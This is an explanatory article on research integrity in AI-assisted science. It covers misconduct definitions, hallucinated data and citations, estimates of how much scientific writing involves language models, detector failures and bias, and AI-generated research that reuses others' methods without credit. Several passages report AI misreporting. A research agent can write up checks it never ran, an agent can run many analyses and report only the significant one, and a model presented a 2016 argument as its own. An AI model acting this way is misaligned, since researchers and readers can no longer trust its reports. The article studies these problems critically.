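# Research integrity and large language models: plagiarism, fabrication, reproducibility and disclosure in AI-assisted science

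## What is research misconduct, and where do language models enter research?

Research integrity means doing research that other people can rely on. Researchers report what they really did and found, credit borrowed work, and keep records that others can check. Research misconduct is the most serious breach of research integrity. Most codes define it in terms of fabrication (making things up), falsification (distorting what is there) and plagiarism (taking someone else's work without credit), all of which are much older than computers.

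Large language models (LLMs, or language models for short) are programs trained on text that produce their output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. They became common in research after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Researchers now use them to search the literature, write analysis code, sort data, draft papers and review other people's papers. Some people use them to cheat, but ordinary use is harder to judge under the old misconduct rules, because a language model can put a made-up number into a paper without anyone intending it.

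### Fabrication, falsification and plagiarism

In the United States, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) sets the misconduct rule for publicly funded biomedical research in *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024). The Public Health Service is a group of HHS agencies that includes the National Institutes of Health (NIH), a major research funder. Universities investigate their own staff under the rule, and HHS's Office of Research Integrity oversees them. The rule applies to allegations that an institution receives on or after 1 January 2026. Earlier allegations stay under the 2005 version unless the institution and the accused both choose the new one in writing.

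Under the rule, fabrication is "making up data or results and recording or reporting them". A technician who writes down blood pressure readings for patients who never came in has fabricated data. Falsification is manipulating materials, equipment or processes, or changing or omitting data or results, so that the record no longer represents the research accurately. Deleting readings that spoil a trend is an example. Plagiarism is appropriating another person's ideas, processes, results or words without appropriate credit. It includes near-verbatim copying that misleads readers about who contributed what, but a stock phrase describing a common method is allowed. The definition of fabrication mentions data and results but not references, so it is unclear whether it covers invented references (citations to works that do not exist).

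### Intent, carelessness and honest error

A false statement in a paper counts as misconduct only if an investigating committee finds that it departs significantly from the accepted practices of the research community and that the person acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. The standard of proof is a preponderance of the evidence, meaning more likely true than not. A person acts intentionally if they aim to carry out the act, knowingly if they are aware of the act, and recklessly if they show "indifference to a known risk of fabrication, falsification, or plagiarism".

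A paper might report 120 participants when only 112 took part. An author who typed 120 to match the planned sample size acted intentionally. An author who noticed a colleague's wrong figure and submitted the paper anyway acted knowingly. An author who knew that an assistant tended to fill gaps in the records with guesses, and submitted the paper without checking, probably acted recklessly. Someone who miscopied the figure from a spreadsheet made an honest error, which the rule excludes from misconduct.

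Carelessness alone is not research misconduct either. Under the Office of Research Integrity's *State of Mind* (2026), a guidance document for universities, a committee can find an author reckless only if the author knew of the risk in the particular circumstances. Showing that the author departed from accepted practice or should have taken more care is not enough. A case can therefore depend on what a researcher knew about a tool's failings. Universities can still address sloppy work under their own policies.

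Committees have to infer all this from evidence such as emails, file metadata and successive versions of a figure. The Office of Research Integrity's *Honest Error* (2025) recommends asking whether the problem happened once or forms a pattern, whether most of the errors shifted the data toward the hypothesis, whether other researchers could easily have made the same mistake, and whether the accused took reasonable steps to correct it. These questions make sense for human mistakes but may work less well for a language model's, since the same tool can repeat an error across several papers, and a draft generated from a prompt that states the hypothesis may favor it without anyone intending that. In August 2026 the Office of Research Integrity released guidance on generative AI, which includes language models and other systems that produce text, images or data on request. The guidance applies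 the existing definitions and creates no new rules, according to *Generative AI in Research*, the University of Arizona's guidelines for its researchers.

### The grey zone

ALLEA's *The European Code of Conduct for Research Integrity* (2023), from the federation of European academies, has nearly the same three definitions as the American rule but attaches no test of intent to them. It is a framework for self-regulation, and national and institutional procedures differ. The code also covers less serious practices. It lists unacknowledged reuse of one's own publications and manipulation of authorship as unacceptable, while the American rule leaves out self-plagiarism and authorship disputes. Other unacceptable practices include misusing statistics, withholding results without justification, citing selectively, slicing one study into many papers, and hiding the use of AI in drafting a publication.

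Researchers usually use the term "questionable research practices" for conduct that falls between misconduct and sound research. The standard example is reporting only the analyses that produced the desired result. Suppose a treatment does nothing, and a team tests it on 20 independent outcomes, counting a result as significant if chance alone would produce it less than 5% of the time. The probability that at least one outcome looks significant is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A paper that reports one significant outcome and omits the other nineteen misleads readers even though it contains no false number. It is hard to say when this becomes falsification, because the American definition includes omitting results so that the record misrepresents the research. Language models affect the problem mainly by making each additional analysis very easy to run.

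### How a language model produces text

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. A 500-word answer takes several hundred rounds of this. During training, developers run the model on enormous amounts of text and adjust its internal numbers, called parameters, so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually came next. Further training favours answers that people or automatic graders rate well.

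Predicting text well requires a lot of information about the world, so the output is very often true, but the basic loop has no step that looks up facts. If a researcher asks for a draft of a methods section and forgets to supply the sample size, the model may leave a blank or produce a question. But after the words "We recruited", a number is by far the most likely kind of continuation, because methods sections usually give one there, and 120, 96 and 150 all fit. If the model fills in a number, the sentence will be specific and well formed but not based on any measurement. Similarly, the surname, year, journal and title in a reference can each fit the preceding text but together describe a paper that nobody wrote. Such output, commonly called hallucination, reads as smoothly as a true sentence, so readers don't get the hesitation and vagueness that often reveal when a person is guessing.

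With a search tool, software runs a query, fetches web pages or papers and places their text in the model's input, so the model can copy a reference from a real record. The search may still miss the key paper or return a discredited one, and the model may cite a real source for a claim that the source does not support.

A research agent is an AI system that carries out several steps of a study by itself. Typically, a language model generates a command, such as analysis code. The surrounding software runs it and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then generates the next command. An agent can clean a dataset, fit a statistical model, draw the figures and write the paper without human intervention, so a mistake in the cleaning carries through to every later step. Because the write-up is also generated text, it can report a check that the agent never ran, and readers need the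 log to confirm that the check took place.

### One study, from idea to publication

Suppose a hospital team wants to know whether a short nap during night shifts reduces nurses' medication errors. In *Research Integrity in the Era of Generative AI*, Ogunniye and Hana describe uses for AI tools at every stage of such a project, beginning with the literature search. A tool can find papers, summarise them and identify gaps in the research. It can also miss the trial that already answered the question, or get a finding backwards, and the team then builds on the mistake.

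The team writes a grant application. NIH (2026) does not consider applications that AI substantially developed, because it does not count them as the applicants' original ideas. It also caps each principal investigator at six applications a year, partly because people are generating more of them with AI tools. At the design stage, a model can suggest survey questions and methods. Ogunniye and Hana cite Messeri and Crockett's concern in *Nature* that AI could narrow the questions researchers ask, and that scientists might "produce more while understanding less". A tendency like this is much harder to test for than a wrong reference.

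When the data arrive, the team has to decide which of the hospital's 4,000 free-text incident reports describe a medication error. Reading them would take weeks, but a language model can sort them in an afternoon. This is a legitimate method if the team states which model and instructions it used and checks a sample by hand. If the model tends to miss errors that nurses describe in ward slang, the study's main outcome will be inaccurate, and readers who aren't told that a model sorted the reports will have no reason to suspect the problem.

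Fraud can also occur at this stage. If too few nurses sign up, a dishonest team member could ask a model for another 40 sets of questionnaire answers. Synthetic data, meaning data that a model generated, have honest uses when the authors label them, but passing them off as answers from real nurses is fabrication. NIH's first example of possible misconduct is AI-generated data with a false account of their origin. For laboratory studies, NIH also warns that altering images with AI without full disclosure may be falsification.

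A model writes the code for the analysis. The code may drop every nurse with a missing answer, or count some nurses twice, and still run without an error and print a tidy table. An agent instructed to find a significant effect can try dozens of variants of the analysis and report only the one that found it. When the team writes the draft, a model can correct the English, which helps authors working in a second language, or it can compose whole sections. Those sections may contain sentences close to someone else's published text, or conclusions stronger than the results support.

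The team posts the paper as a preprint, a public version that has not yet been peer reviewed, and submits it to a journal. In peer review, the editor sends the manuscript to a few researchers in the field, who judge whether the methods support the conclusions and advise the editor to accept it, reject it or ask for changes. Reviewers mostly work from the manuscript and trust that the study happened, so they may well catch a weak design but have little chance of detecting competently invented data. They can also use a language model to write the review, which may expose a confidential manuscript to an outside company and produce a fluent report from a reviewer who has not read the paper. NIH prohibits generative AI in reviewers' critiques of grant applications, while ALLEA asks people who assess papers or applications to disclose their use of it.

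### What happens when a published paper is wrong

Suppose a reader notices that the error counts in the nap paper do not match the hospital's own figures. If the mistake is limited and the team has accurate data to replace it, the journal can publish a correction. If the doubts are serious but the facts are unclear, it can publish an expression of concern, a notice that warns readers while someone investigates. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journal editors, issued separate guidance on these notices in 2025. COPE recommends one when settling a credible concern will take some time, for example several months, according to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*. The notice may lead to a correction, a retraction or no change, and it can stay up permanently if nobody resolves the concern.

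A retraction is the journal's public notice that readers should no longer rely on the paper. COPE's *Retraction Guidelines* (2019) already advised editors to consider retraction for unreliable findings whether the cause was misconduct or an honest error, such as a miscalculation, so the number of retractions is a poor measure of fraud. The 2025 version lists undisclosed AI involvement among the kinds of misrepresentation that call for retraction. It also tells editors not to hold back a retraction because authors are uncooperative or a university has not finished its investigation. But COPE sets no deadline, and Andrew Grey of the University of Auckland, who has identified many problematic papers, told Retraction Watch that a notice can take many months to appear after the decision to retract.

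### Fraud, unnoticed error and hidden method

A language model could damage the nap study in three ways. First, it can be a tool for fraud, as when someone uses it to produce fake questionnaire answers and submits them as real. A person commits the deception, but the model reduces the effort and skill it takes. Second, it can introduce errors, such as an invented reference or a wrong sample size, that go unnoticed because nobody checked. No one meant to deceive, and whether the American rule applies to the author depends on what the author knew of the risk. Third, it can be an undisclosed part of the method, as when it sorts the incident reports, perhaps very well, and the paper never mentions it. Even if every number is right, readers cannot judge or repeat that step.

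One paper can have all of these problems, and readers often can't tell them apart from the finished text. A false number in a table looks the same whether an author asked for it, overlooked it or got it from an undisclosed model. The difference is in the prompts, code and raw data behind the paper, so the University of Arizona advises its researchers to keep copies of all their chat logs.

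## How much scientific writing involves language models, and can it be detected?

Only about 0.1% of papers declare any use of AI, according to Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed as 0.1 per cent of papers declare AI*, and readers rarely see the prompts and chat logs behind a paper. Researchers who want to know how much scientific text involves language models therefore have to study the wording. Some collect sentences that a chatbot obviously wrote. Others measure how the vocabulary of whole fields has shifted, which lets them estimate totals but not identify particular papers. An editor can try an AI-text detector, a classifier that estimates whether a language model wrote a passage, on one manuscript, but single documents are much harder to judge than whole fields.

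### Phrases left behind by chatbots

A 2024 paper on lithium-metal batteries opened with the words "Certainly, here is a possible introduction for your topic". The authors had apparently pasted in a chatbot's reply without removing its preamble, and the journal later retracted the paper.

A public database gathers suspected cases like this one. Almost half of its first 500 entries mentioned the date at which the model's training data ended, in phrases such as "as of my last knowledge update". Of the 500, 58 contained "regenerate response", the label of a button in early versions of ChatGPT. The database later grew to 768 cases and held 1,054 by May 2026, according to Rock-Torcivia (2026), in *Analyses find thousands of scientific papers with AI-generated errors*.

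Journals had retracted or corrected only 15 of the first 500 papers (3%), and the share was still tiny when the total reached 768. In five cases, the journal changed the article without publishing a notice. Only one of the five formal corrections brought the article into line with the publisher's policy on declaring AI use.

A chatbot button label left in a paper is harmless in itself, but it can lead readers to more serious problems. One PLOS ONE paper had the words "regenerate response" in its reference list. This prompted a check of the whole list, and 18 of the 76 references appeared not to exist. The paper might never have attracted attention if the authors had deleted that phrase.

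This is why the database can only give a minimum. One careful read-through removes the telltale phrase but may leave every factual error in place, and a case has to be noticed and reported before it can enter the database. The journals in it tend to have more citations and higher publication fees than other journals, but they are also much bigger. The median journal in the database published 363 papers in 2023, against 42 for the rest. It therefore had far more chances to miss a telltale phrase, so the pattern doesn't necessarily mean that well-resourced journals are especially careless.

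### Excess words

Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, adapted a method that epidemiologists use to estimate the deaths caused by a pandemic, which compares the number of deaths with the number expected from earlier years. They applied it to words in 15.1 million English abstracts from 2010 to 2024 in PubMed, a large index of biomedical papers. For each word, they computed the share of abstracts containing it, extended the 2021–2022 trend to 2024, and compared the result with the actual share that year.

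"Delves" appeared 28 times as often as expected. "Potential", a much more common word, appeared in an extra 5.2% of all abstracts. During the COVID pandemic, nearly all the excess words, those used more often than expected, were about subject matter, such as "remdesivir". In 2024, nearly all were matters of style, and two-thirds were verbs. It is hard to think of a new research topic that would make authors in every field use "delves" more often.

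Kobak and colleagues estimated that language models processed at least 13.5% of PubMed abstracts in 2024. PubMed adds about 1.5 million papers a year, so this is about 200,000 papers. They compared the share of abstracts containing at least one word from a chosen group with the share expected from past trends. For example, if 10% were expected and 23.5% contained such a word, a language model must have processed at least 13.5% of the abstracts, assuming people's own writing habits hadn't changed. The reported figure is the average of results from two groups of words, 291 rare ones (13.6%) and ten common ones such as "crucial" and "insights" (13.4%).

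The true share could be much higher, because the 135 extra abstracts don't include those that a model edited without adding one of the words, or those that would have contained one anyway. Turning this lower bound into an estimate requires knowing how often text from a model contains the words.

### The mixture model

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*, measured this directly. They treated new scientific text as a blend of two sources:

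observed = (1 − α) × human + α × model

Here α is the fraction of sentences that come from a language model. The human word frequencies come from papers written before ChatGPT, and the model frequencies come from text the researchers generated with a language model. If a word occurs in 2% of human sentences, 10% of model sentences and 3.6% of new sentences, then α = (3.6 − 2) / (10 − 2), or 20%. The real calculation uses many words at once and finds the α that makes the observed sentences most probable. *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (2026), which reuses the method, reports an error below 3.5% in tests on text where α was known.

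Liang and colleagues applied the method to 1,121,912 preprints and papers from January 2020 to September 2024. Scimex's *Which scientists are using AI-generated language in their research papers?* reports the results as 22% for computer science and up to 9% for mathematics and for the Nature portfolio, the journals of *Nature*'s publisher. These are shares of sentences, so they can't be compared with the 13.5% of abstracts. The 22% could mean that a model wrote about a fifth of the sentences in every paper, or every sentence in about a fifth of the papers.

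The estimate also depends on which model researchers use to generate the comparison text and how they prompt it. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, cite two mixture-model studies of computer science abstracts from early 2024, one of which estimated 18% and the other 35%.

### The newest estimates

Holzwarth and colleagues avoided the need for generated text by choosing so many marker words that almost any paper a model had edited would contain at least one. The model term in the equation is then close to 100%, and the share of AI-assisted papers becomes (observed − human) / (1 − human). In the example above, that gives 13.5 / 90, or 15%. Adding more words makes the estimate more accurate, but it becomes unstable once nearly every human-written paper contains one too. On simulated data where the true share was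 known, the method was off by less than two percentage points.

They ran it on 1.19 million open-access biomedical papers published between 2017 and 2025, with 2018–2022 as the baseline. "Full paper" in the table means everything from the Introduction to the Discussion.

| Share showing signs of a language model | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 9% | 31% | 53% | 68% |
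| Full paper | 19% | 52% | 77% | 89% |
| Random 255-word passage from the full paper | 7% | 21% | 36% | 40% |
| Random 255-word passage from the Methods | 3% | 14% | 28% | 32% |
| Random 255-word passage from the Discussion | 10% | 35% | 57% | 68% |

The 89% includes a paper if a model edited any part of it, and only 40% of randomly chosen passages show signs of model use. A paper by a hospital team that had a model tidy up its English counts the same as an invented study sold by a business.

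The estimate is also sensitive to changes in how people write. For a comparison between countries, Holzwarth and colleagues used a fixed set of 251 marker words. At least one of these appeared in 83% of papers in 2022 and in 95% in 2025, from which they estimated that 68% of papers were AI-assisted in 2025. In effect, that estimate comes from the fall in the share of papers with no marker words, from 17% to 5%. If people had picked up some of the vocabulary from reading AI-edited text, and 90% of unassisted papers in 2025 would have contained a marker word, the same 95% would imply that only half of the papers were AI-assisted.

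Holzwarth and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but think that people's vocabulary changes more slowly than that. They also note that some authors now avoid words like "delve", which lowers the estimate. Surveys also support them. In one by the publisher Wiley in mid-2025, over 70% of respondents used language models for help with writing. It seems safe to say that most biomedical papers now involve a language model somewhere, though the exact figure of 89% is less certain.

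An estimate from two years earlier was much lower. In *Almost Nobody Is Using ChatGPT to Write Academic Science Papers (Yet)*, Desaire, Isom and Hua (2024) examined 19,000 introductions from 2023 and early 2024 in ten journals published by MDPI. They estimated that authors had used ChatGPT for writing or significant editing in 1 to 3% of them. Holzwarth and colleagues' method gives 11% for the introductions of biomedical papers in 2023, so part of the gap between the old and new figures comes from differences in method, including how much editing counts as use.

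The growth extends beyond medicine. Physics World describes an analysis in which Yi Bu of Peking University and colleagues found steep increases in every scientific discipline since 2023.

### Detectors and base rates

An editor judging a single manuscript can't rely on averages across a million abstracts. Many AI-text detectors score a passage by its perplexity, a measure of how improbable its words are under a language model's predictions. Language models tend to produce predictable words, so detectors treat low perplexity as a sign of AI text. Many people also write predictably, so detectors can mistake their writing for AI text.

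Even a very good detector can be wrong about many of the papers it flags if AI-written papers are rare. Suppose a detector catches 90% of AI-written papers and wrongly flags 1% of human-written ones, and a journal runs it on 10,000 submissions. If 10% of the submissions are AI-written, it flags 900 of those 1,000 papers and 90 of the other 9,000, so about 91% of its flags are right. If only 1% are AI-written, it flags 90 of those 100 papers and 99 of the other 9,900, so about 48% of its flags are right, and an editor who accused every flagged author would be wrong more often than not.

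If 89% of submissions involve a model, the level of use Holzwarth and colleagues found for the end of 2025, and the detector works equally well on light editing, nearly every flag is right. But 890 of the 1,979 papers that pass are also AI-assisted, so a clean result means very little. A flag doesn't mean much either, because most authors use a model. Editors have better reason to worry about text that nobody checked or a study that never took place, and a detector doesn't measure either of these.

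Real detectors have done much worse than the imaginary one. In a doctoral dissertation, *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing*, Liang (2025), who was also lead author of the mixture-model study, tested several detectors on peer reviews from before ChatGPT, mixed with known proportions of AI-generated sentences, from zero to 25%. Whatever the true proportion, a detector called RADAR labelled more than 99% of the sentences as AI-generated, and another, Deepfake Text Detect, labelled 0.2 or 0.3%. Liang thinks this is probably because the detectors were trained on general internet text, which doesn't look much like a conference review.

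Detectors have also been easy to fool. Liang generated scientific abstracts with ChatGPT, and the best of seven detectors caught 68% of them. Liang then used one more prompt to make the language more technical, and the best detection rate fell to 28%.

These tests date from 2023 and 2024. Both detectors and language models have changed since, so the figures can't be taken as error rates for products on sale in 2026. The results are still a good reason to ask whether a vendor measured its detector's accuracy on scientific text, and on text that someone has edited.

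People aren't reliable detectors either. Rock-Torcivia describes a 2023 test in which researchers read medical abstracts, missed a third of those that ChatGPT had written, and wrongly attributed 14% of the human-written ones to AI. At those rates, if 10% of abstracts were AI-written, only about 35% of the abstracts that readers attributed to AI would be AI-written.

### Writers whose first language is not English

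Detectors wrongly flag some groups of writers more often than others. Liang ran seven detectors on essays that non-native speakers had written for TOEFL, an English proficiency test, and on essays by American eighth-graders. The detectors were almost perfect on the American essays, but they wrongly classified more than half of the TOEFL essays as AI-generated. If 10% of a group's papers are AI-written, and a detector flags 90% of those and half of the rest, only one in six flagged papers is AI-written.

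Schoolchildren and TOEFL candidates differ in more than their first language, so the comparison alone doesn't prove much about the cause. But Liang also changed the vocabulary directly. When ChatGPT rewrote the TOEFL essays with word choices closer to a native speaker's, the detectors flagged far fewer of them. When it simplified the words in the American essays, the detectors flagged more. So honest writers with a small vocabulary risked being accused of using a language model, and having ChatGPT revise their word choices was one way to lower that risk.

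Holzwarth and colleagues estimated that 72% of 2025 papers from countries without a native English-speaking majority were AI-assisted, compared with 37% from countries with one. Among countries that publish many papers, the estimate was highest for South Korea (85%) and lowest for the UK (28%). Before ChatGPT, the marker words appeared in 79% of papers from the non-native group and 92% of papers from the native group, but by 2025 this difference had almost vanished.

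Some of the gap in use between native and non-native speakers may not be real. Kobak and colleagues suggest that native speakers may use language models just as often but be better at noticing and removing unnatural words, in which case a word-based method would undercount their use. Either way, a journal that treats signs of AI as grounds for suspicion will mostly investigate people who write in a second language, even if its detector makes no mistakes.

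### More papers, and less information in the prose

In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied what happens after researchers start using language models. They collected 2.1 million preprints from January 2018 to June 2024 from arXiv (mostly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences and law). To find AI-assisted abstracts, they compared word frequencies in abstracts from before 2023 with those in versions rewritten by GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. They treated an author's first flagged abstract as the moment of adoption, then compared that author's output before and after adoption with that of similar authors who had no flagged papers.

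Researchers who adopted language models went on to post 36% more papers on arXiv, 53% more on bioRxiv and 60% more on SSRN. The increase was largest for researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, reaching 89% on bioRxiv. For researchers with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries, it ranged from 24% to 46%. One would expect this pattern if the main benefit is easier writing in a second language.

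But the study can't show that language models caused the increase. A researcher who has an unusually productive year posts more abstracts, which gives the method more chances to flag language model use, so higher output could cause the apparent adoption rather than result from it. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and note that their data end before more capable reasoning models arrived.

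They also scored each text for complexity, based on the length of its sentences and words, and used publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference as a rough measure of quality. More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication in papers without signs of AI, but a lower chance in AI-assisted papers. The same reversal appeared in reviewers' scores for the 7,243 papers submitted to ICLR 2024, a major machine learning conference. Elaborate academic prose used to take effort and skill, so it gave editors and reviewers a weak clue to how much care had gone into a paper, but now anyone can produce it with a language model.

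AI wording should not be taken as a sign of bad research in itself. After adoption, authors cited slightly newer and less famous work, and on two of the three archives they cited more books, so there is little sign that they had stopped reading. The method also almost certainly misses authors who heavily edit a model's output. The papers it flags therefore probably include a disproportionate number whose authors pasted in the text with little revision, and that lack of care could explain much of the reversal.

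## When does using a language model amount to plagiarism?

The American rule on plagiarism covers only what someone takes from another person, so publishing text that a language model wrote is not plagiarism in itself. But developers train models on other people's work, so the output can contain those people's sentences or ideas without attribution, and an author may paste them in without realising it.

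### Four ways to borrow

Suppose the hospital team studying naps asks a model to draft the background section of its paper, and one paragraph matches a published review word for word. Models sometimes reproduce passages from their training text, especially ones that appeared many times, because training made those exact sequences of words very probable. Using the paragraph without crediting the review is plagiarism by the usual definition, because the words are someone else's even though a model supplied them.

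The paragraph might instead follow the review sentence by sentence in different words. The American rule explicitly includes near-verbatim copying, so swapping a few synonyms doesn't help. A thorough rewording may no longer copy the words, but the definition also covers ideas and results, so the team still has to cite the review. A real paraphrase with a citation is ordinary scholarly practice.

The model might also suggest a method that another group has already published, such as measuring nurses' alertness by how fast they type. The definition covers this even though no sentences match, because it includes ideas and processes. This kind of borrowing is the hardest to notice, since the team has no particular reason to look for a source. It is also hard to judge, because two groups can think of the same method independently, which isn't plagiarism. That defence is weaker if the model's training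 text included the earlier paper, but outsiders usually can't find out whether it did.

Finally, the team might type its own findings and arguments into a prompt and publish the model's wording as the team's own. The American definition doesn't cover this, because the team has taken nothing from another person.

In the other three cases, whether the plagiarism is also misconduct depends on what the team knew. An author who had never seen the source could be guilty only of failing to look for it.

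### Plagiarism without a victim

One could argue that the American definition gets the last case right. If plagiarism is a kind of theft, it requires a victim, and a model has no career or reputation and loses nothing when someone else takes credit for its sentences.

The opposing argument is that plagiarism is wrong because it misleads readers about who did the work. A student who buys an essay from a willing ghostwriter hasn't robbed anyone but has still deceived the teacher who grades it. Some definitions reflect this view. *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2025), a study of AI-generated research, used one that covers unacknowledged work from "another source", "with or without consent of the original author". A language model could count as a source under that wording.

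The ghostwriter example shows that deception can be wrong even when no one's work is stolen. But whether readers are deceived depends on what they assume about who wrote the text. Most biomedical papers now show signs of language model use, so few readers of a methods section can be confident that the authors chose every word, and it matters little to them if the authors didn't. It matters much more to someone grading a thesis or judging a philosophy essay in which the writing is a large part of the work.

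The argument from deception also mainly supports disclosure. ALLEA's European code lists hidden AI drafting separately from plagiarism, which seems the better classification. A team that publishes its own findings in a model's words may have concealed how it wrote the paper, but calling this plagiarism puts it in the same category as taking a colleague's discovery.

### How text-matching software works

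Journals and universities usually screen for plagiarism with text-matching software such as Turnitin. These programs cut a document into short overlapping sequences of words, look for the same sequences in a large collection of web pages and publications, and report how much of the document matches.

The sentence "Nurses who took a short nap during night shifts made fewer medication errors" has 13 words and therefore nine sequences of five consecutive words. If a copyist changes "short" to "brief", the five sequences containing that word no longer match, but the other four do, so software that compares these sequences can still find the source. If the copyist writes "Mistakes with drugs fell when nursing staff slept briefly on overnight duty", no sequence matches, although the claim is the same. Translating the sentence into Spanish has the same effect unless the software also compares texts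 across languages. Commercial products are more elaborate, but any method that relies on shared wording has the same weakness.

A high score doesn't prove plagiarism either, because quotations, reference lists and standard descriptions of methods also match other documents. Someone has to read the matching passages to judge whether they are plagiarized.

Disguising a copied text used to take some effort and a good command of the language, but a language model can reword or translate a whole paper in one go. AI-text detectors don't solve this problem because they can't identify the source of the ideas.

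Some search tools compare meaning instead of wording. They convert each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages about similar things get similar lists. In principle, a paraphrase should have an embedding close to that of its source.

### Borrowed ideas in AI-generated research

Gupta and Pruthi tested whether AI-generated research takes its ideas from existing papers. In an earlier study by Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), researchers had rated a model's proposals as more novel than those written by people. The raters judged novelty and feasibility but were not asked to look for papers the ideas might have come from.

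Gupta and Pruthi asked 13 experts in natural language processing to do that with 50 documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, had generated 36 of them as new proposals on 12 topics that matched the experts' specialties. The other 14 were public examples from earlier projects: four proposals from Si and colleagues, and ten papers from The AI Scientist, a system that generates complete machine learning papers.

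The experts scored each document from 1 to 5. A 5 meant the method corresponded piece by piece to that of one or two earlier papers, and a 4 meant a significant part combined methods from two or three. A 1 meant it was completely original. Gupta and Pruthi counted 4 and 5 as plagiarism, and emailed the researchers who wrote the supposed source papers to ask whether they agreed.

Those authors confirmed 12 of the 50 cases (24%), seven with a score of 5 and five with a score of 4. Another six cases scored 4 or 5 but were unconfirmed because the authors could not be reached, and including them raises the share to 36%. Only two documents scored 1. The confirmed share was higher among the showcased examples (five of 14) than among the new proposals (seven of 36), though the numbers are small and different experts scored the two groups.

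One of the showcased proposals, "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", described a way to estimate how uncertain a language model is about its answers. Its method matched the one in a 2023 paper by Lin, Trivedi and Sun step for step, but with new names. For example, it used "resonance graph" for what the earlier paper called a "weighted adjacency matrix", a table of how strongly each pair of items is connected. Lin, Trivedi and Sun confirmed the match.

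The automatic checks missed nearly all of these cases. Every document with a confirmed score of 5 had already passed a check in which a language model searched an academic database for similar papers. Turnitin found none of the sources for the 12 confirmed cases, and OpenScholar, which searches embeddings of passages from 45 million papers, found only one of them.

Gupta and Pruthi then ran a larger test in which they knew the source of each plagiarised text. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, write disguised versions of 480 published papers and measured how often two models detected the plagiarism.

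| What the checking model had to work with | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The proposal and its source, side by side | 88.8% | 89.0% |
| The proposal and a search of an academic database | 51.3% | 68.5% |
| The proposal alone | 1.3% | 32.7% |

The models were good at recognising a copy when given the original, so the main difficulty was finding the original among millions of papers. On a subset of 36 proposals, Turnitin and OpenScholar both scored zero. Every proposal in the test was plagiarised, so a program that always answered "plagiarised" would have scored 100%, and the results don't show how often these methods would wrongly flag original work.

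### How much weight the 24% can bear

Fifty documents is a small sample. Even if they had been chosen at random, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 14% to 37%. The documents also came from a single field, and Gupta and Pruthi found the experts through their own professional networks.

The experts' instructions also stated the study's hypothesis and recommended the mindset "I am suspicious of LLMs being able to generate novel research". Gupta and Pruthi acknowledge that this could have inflated the scores, which is why they asked the source authors. Their published totals imply that the source authors rejected six of the 18 accusations they answered. If the source authors had rejected the same share of the six unanswered accusations, the final figure would have been 32%.

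A third of the accusations failed, which also shows how hard it is to distinguish similarity from copying. One confirmed case was "DualDiff", a paper by The AI Scientist about diffusion models, which generate data by gradually removing noise. It combined the outputs of two networks using learned weights, which matched a mechanism in the source paper. But combining several networks in this way is common in machine learning, and reasonable people could disagree about when a new use of the technique needs to cite a particular paper. The source authors aren't neutral judges either. Researchers generally like their influence to be recognised, so their rejections of an accusation are more convincing than their confirmations.

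The biggest gap is the lack of a human comparison. Machine learning researchers often adapt each other's methods, and some of their proposals would surely get a 4 or 5 from an expert determined to find a source. If 15% of human proposals did, most of the 24% would reflect how the field works rather than a failing specific to language models. Giving the same experts a mixture of human and AI proposals, without saying which was which, would settle this with fairly little effort.

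The figure may also be too low, because the experts had limited time and any source they missed counted in the document's favour. The study is good evidence that a model can present an existing method as new and get it past both software and expert readers. It is much weaker evidence of how often this happens, and its estimate applies to a 2024 model with fairly simple prompts.

### Missing credit in AI mathematics

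Far more capable models have since raised the problem of credit in major mathematical results. In 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 80-year-old unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs among a set of points can be exactly the same distance apart. Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard, whom OpenAI had asked to comment on the proof, said that the proof did not credit very similar ideas in the literature. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, she said this would be "professional malpractice" if a human who knew of those results had done it.

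That condition is hard to apply here. A model may have been trained on the relevant paper while the people who publish its proof have never heard of it. They haven't knowingly taken anything, but the earlier mathematician still loses the credit. Not knowing is a weaker excuse with every documented case, because people who publish AI-generated proofs now know that credit may be missing and can ask specialists to look for it.

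In August 2026, OpenAI published ten more results from its model Astra. One improved the best known estimate of how densely balls can be packed in spaces of very high dimension. Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University said that the proof depended on an argument from a 2016 paper Miller co-authored, and that the model had presented it as its own. Miller called this deliberate and said it pointed to research misconduct, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*. The missing citation alone doesn't show that anyone at OpenAI knew about the 2016 paper.

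Another of the ten results combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Francesco Fournier-Facio of Cambridge thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to credit this earlier work in their paper, and blamed the company's publicity instead. The announcement, which OpenAI later corrected, had said there had been no progress on the problems' main results for at least a decade. The company said it was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians and would make small updates to the paper.

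A dispute over OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, concerned unpublished ideas. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI had followed directions from his work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. Scientific American reported that Buckmaster had used an OpenAI model for that work, and that he says the company denied giving its own model access to his prompts but wouldn't say whether it had trained on user data. OpenAI denied using the pair's ideas, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, but later credited both men for concurrent work and offered to recognise their priority on a related problem. If a model did learn an idea from someone's private prompts, a literature search wouldn't reveal it.

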